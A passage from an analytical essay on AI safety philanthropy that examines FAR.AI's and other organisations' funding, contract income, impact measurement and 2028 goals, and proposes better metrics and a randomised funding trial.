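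AI safety is attracting more donors. According to *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), the running total on Longview Philanthropy's website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026. *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes Nan Ransohoff's rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give an extra $37 billion a year. The estimate covers all causes, but even a tiny fraction of that money would greatly increase AI safety funding. It would also make the field more dependent on wealth from the companies it examines.

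### Earning money from contracts

FAR.AI earned $429,091 from services in 2024, or 1.8% of its revenue. Some of this may have come from clients other than AI developers, so developers' fees were probably a smaller share. METR reported no such income.

Under the 10% cap in *We are committed to transparency*, developers' payments can never exceed one ninth of FAR.AI's other income. If that other income, including grants, fell to $5 million, developers could pay at most about $556,000, so their fees can't replace a lost donor. The cap is looser when FAR.AI receives much more than it spends, as in 2024, when it would have allowed $2.4 million, equal to 28% of spending. A cap based on spending would be a better guide to how much the organisation relies on developers.

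Government contracts have no cap, but FAR.AI offers discounts to public bodies and sometimes works for them free of charge. If a contract's price doesn't cover its full cost, donors have to pay the rest, so winning more such contracts makes the organisation more dependent on donors.

Paying customers can give faster feedback than donors. *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that donor-funded organisations often lack contact with reality and wait roughly three to twelve months for feedback from donors. A customer who finds a test useless can complain the same week. But customers judge whether the work solved their own problem, and may not care whether it made anyone else safer.

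Contract work also needs the same staff as research. A developer releasing a model next month has a deadline and a budget, whereas no client is waiting for the next SOLiD experiment. FAR.AI's leaders must approve each contract for its fit with the mission, but almost any test of a frontier model would qualify. A stricter rule would be to accept only work that FAR.AI would ask donors to fund if the client withdrew.

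### Why results are hard to measure

Each stage produces something different, and an organisation can do well at one while achieving nothing overall. A method may work in experiments and never reach a product, or reach a product and make little difference to safety. Donors ultimately want to prevent a disaster, but nobody can observe one that doesn't happen.

Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose FAR.AI and another tester independently find the same flaw, and the developer fixes it. The developer would have fixed it without FAR.AI, so FAR.AI's counterfactual impact was zero. The other tester's was also zero, although the flaw would have remained if neither had looked. If each claims the whole fix in its annual report, a funder reading both will count the same fix twice.

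A funder has to decide before the tests, when nobody knows which testers will find which flaws, so it has to estimate probabilities. If other testers would catch 60% of the flaws that FAR.AI finds, then FAR.AI adds about four fixes for every ten that follow its reports. Any such percentage is a guess, because nobody runs the same release twice with different testers.

CAIS has at least asked researchers what they could have done without its computing cluster. In 2023 the cluster supported 63 research projects and 36 papers, and 70% of surveyed researchers said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without it, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Researchers who want to keep using free chips have a reason to say this, and some would presumably have done a smaller version anyway. Their answers are still more useful than the number of papers. CAIS could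 improve the survey by also asking rejected applicants what became of their projects.

### A measure for each stage

Annual reviews mostly count activity. *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports that FAR.AI's Berkeley office hosted more than 1,000 visitor-days, which measures attendance but not what visitors did differently afterwards. METR's November 2025 progress report names the models it evaluated and links to published evaluations. Readers can check that work, but they can't see how much it changed the models.

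| Stage | Misleading measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Papers accepted at conferences | Share of main findings that an unconnected team has reproduced within two years |
| Field-building | Attendance or visitor-days | Difference a year later between borderline applicants who got a place and those who didn't |
| Applied research | Size of the largest model tested | Improvement over the simplest alternative at the same cost, on data the team didn't make |
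| Adoption | Number of developers worked with | Share of reported flaws that are still fixed in the developer's next model |
| Incentives and policy | Officials met or briefed | Specific changes to a rule or purchase that an official attributes to the organisation's evidence |

These measures can mislead too. Researchers could choose easy findings to reproduce, and officials may be generous to people they like. An outside reviewer should therefore pick which findings, flaws and decisions to examine.

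An integrated organisation also needs to measure its pipeline, because the main justification for integration is fewer failed hand-offs. It should publish how many methods entered each stage during the year, how many moved on, how many it stopped and why, and how long each had been waiting. A funder could ask specialists what happened to the methods they passed on and compare their answers with these records. Keeping the records might take one full-time employee, at an assumed cost of $200,000, or about 1% of a $17 million budget.

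### FAR.AI's goals for 2028

By 2028, FAR.AI aims "to achieve 3-5 major technical breakthroughs", influence the adoption of safety standards by frontier developers, and inform key decision makers. Only the first goal includes a number, and FAR.AI hasn't defined what counts as a major technical breakthrough.

According to the announcement, FAR.AI's research directions could prove as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Three breakthroughs of that size in three years would be exceptional for any laboratory. It would be more reasonable to count a method if an outside team has reproduced it on a frontier-scale model and at least one developer uses it. SOLiD would count if it met both conditions. Papers and prizes wouldn't be enough, and the goal would fail if fewer than three methods qualified by the end of 2028. FAR.AI should name its candidates now, so it can't choose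 them after seeing which ones worked.

Informing decision makers is an easy goal, and FAR.AI has arguably already met it through its Washington conferences and its work for the EU AI Office. An official decision would be better evidence if it cited FAR.AI's results and officials said they would have decided differently without them. The EU project is the best opportunity for this. If the AI Office used none of the project's tests or risk thresholds by the time it ended, that would count heavily against FAR.AI. However, the project's final results may arrive just after the deadline.

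The goal on standards is the most useful one to rewrite, because FAR.AI now has a standard and a starting point. As it stands, a single developer mentioning the standard in a blog post could count as influence. A version that could fail would be:

*By 31 December 2028, at least half of the frontier developers whose models fail FAR.AI's Minimal Standard when first tested will have released two successive leading models that pass it. An outside team will run the tests, including attacks that the developers haven't seen. At least one of these developers will also have confirmed to an independent reviewer that it changed its safeguards because of the standard.*

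Developers that passed at the beginning don't count, since FAR.AI can't take credit for defences they already had. Requiring two models avoids counting a fix that disappears in the next release, as Google's did. The confirmation is needed because safeguards may improve for other reasons, including new laws. If every developer passed but none credited the standard, the public would be safer, but FAR.AI would have missed its goal.

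### What outside reviewers say

Grantmakers have published little about why they prefer an integrated organisation or a specialist. In its record of its April 2025 grant, Coefficient says that FAR.AI's events help to build and coordinate the fields of safety research and governance, but doesn't discuss whether a dedicated events organisation would do this better. The size of Coefficient's grants that year shows considerable confidence in FAR.AI, but not necessarily in integration, because a funder may simply trust the people in charge or find one large grant easier to manage than several small ones.

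Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants three times, reviews dozens of organisations in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many from organisations that were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. Gleave's case for integration depends on a shortage of capable partners, but if good organisations now outnumber the grants available, a funder could fill some gaps by paying specialists. Mowshowitz says he had little time, did not seriously investigate most of the organisations and relied on rules of thumb.

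Other reviewers begin with the kind of work they want. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is a large shareholder in Anthropic. Tallinn wants restrictive measures, such as liability laws and limits on training runs, as well as constructive ones, such as AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. An integrated organisation could apply under either heading, as could a law centre or a mathematics group. Dickens, in a review for Rethink Priorities, favours policy and advocacy because they receive less money than research, which is a reason to fund such work at any organisation, integrated or not.

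None of these reviewers compares integrated and specialist organisations fairly. A fair comparison would give both the same money, time and kind of problem, and would include the projects that failed. A large funder could, for example, choose ten promising methods, assign five at random to an integrated organisation and the rest to specialists with a paid coordinator, and have outsiders record how far each method got in two years. Ten methods would be too few to detect a small difference, and perhaps none would reach a product by then. But the funder would learn where the hand-offs failed and what each one cost. At $1 million a method, the trial would cost $10 million, less than a third of what Coefficient granted FAR.AI in 2025.
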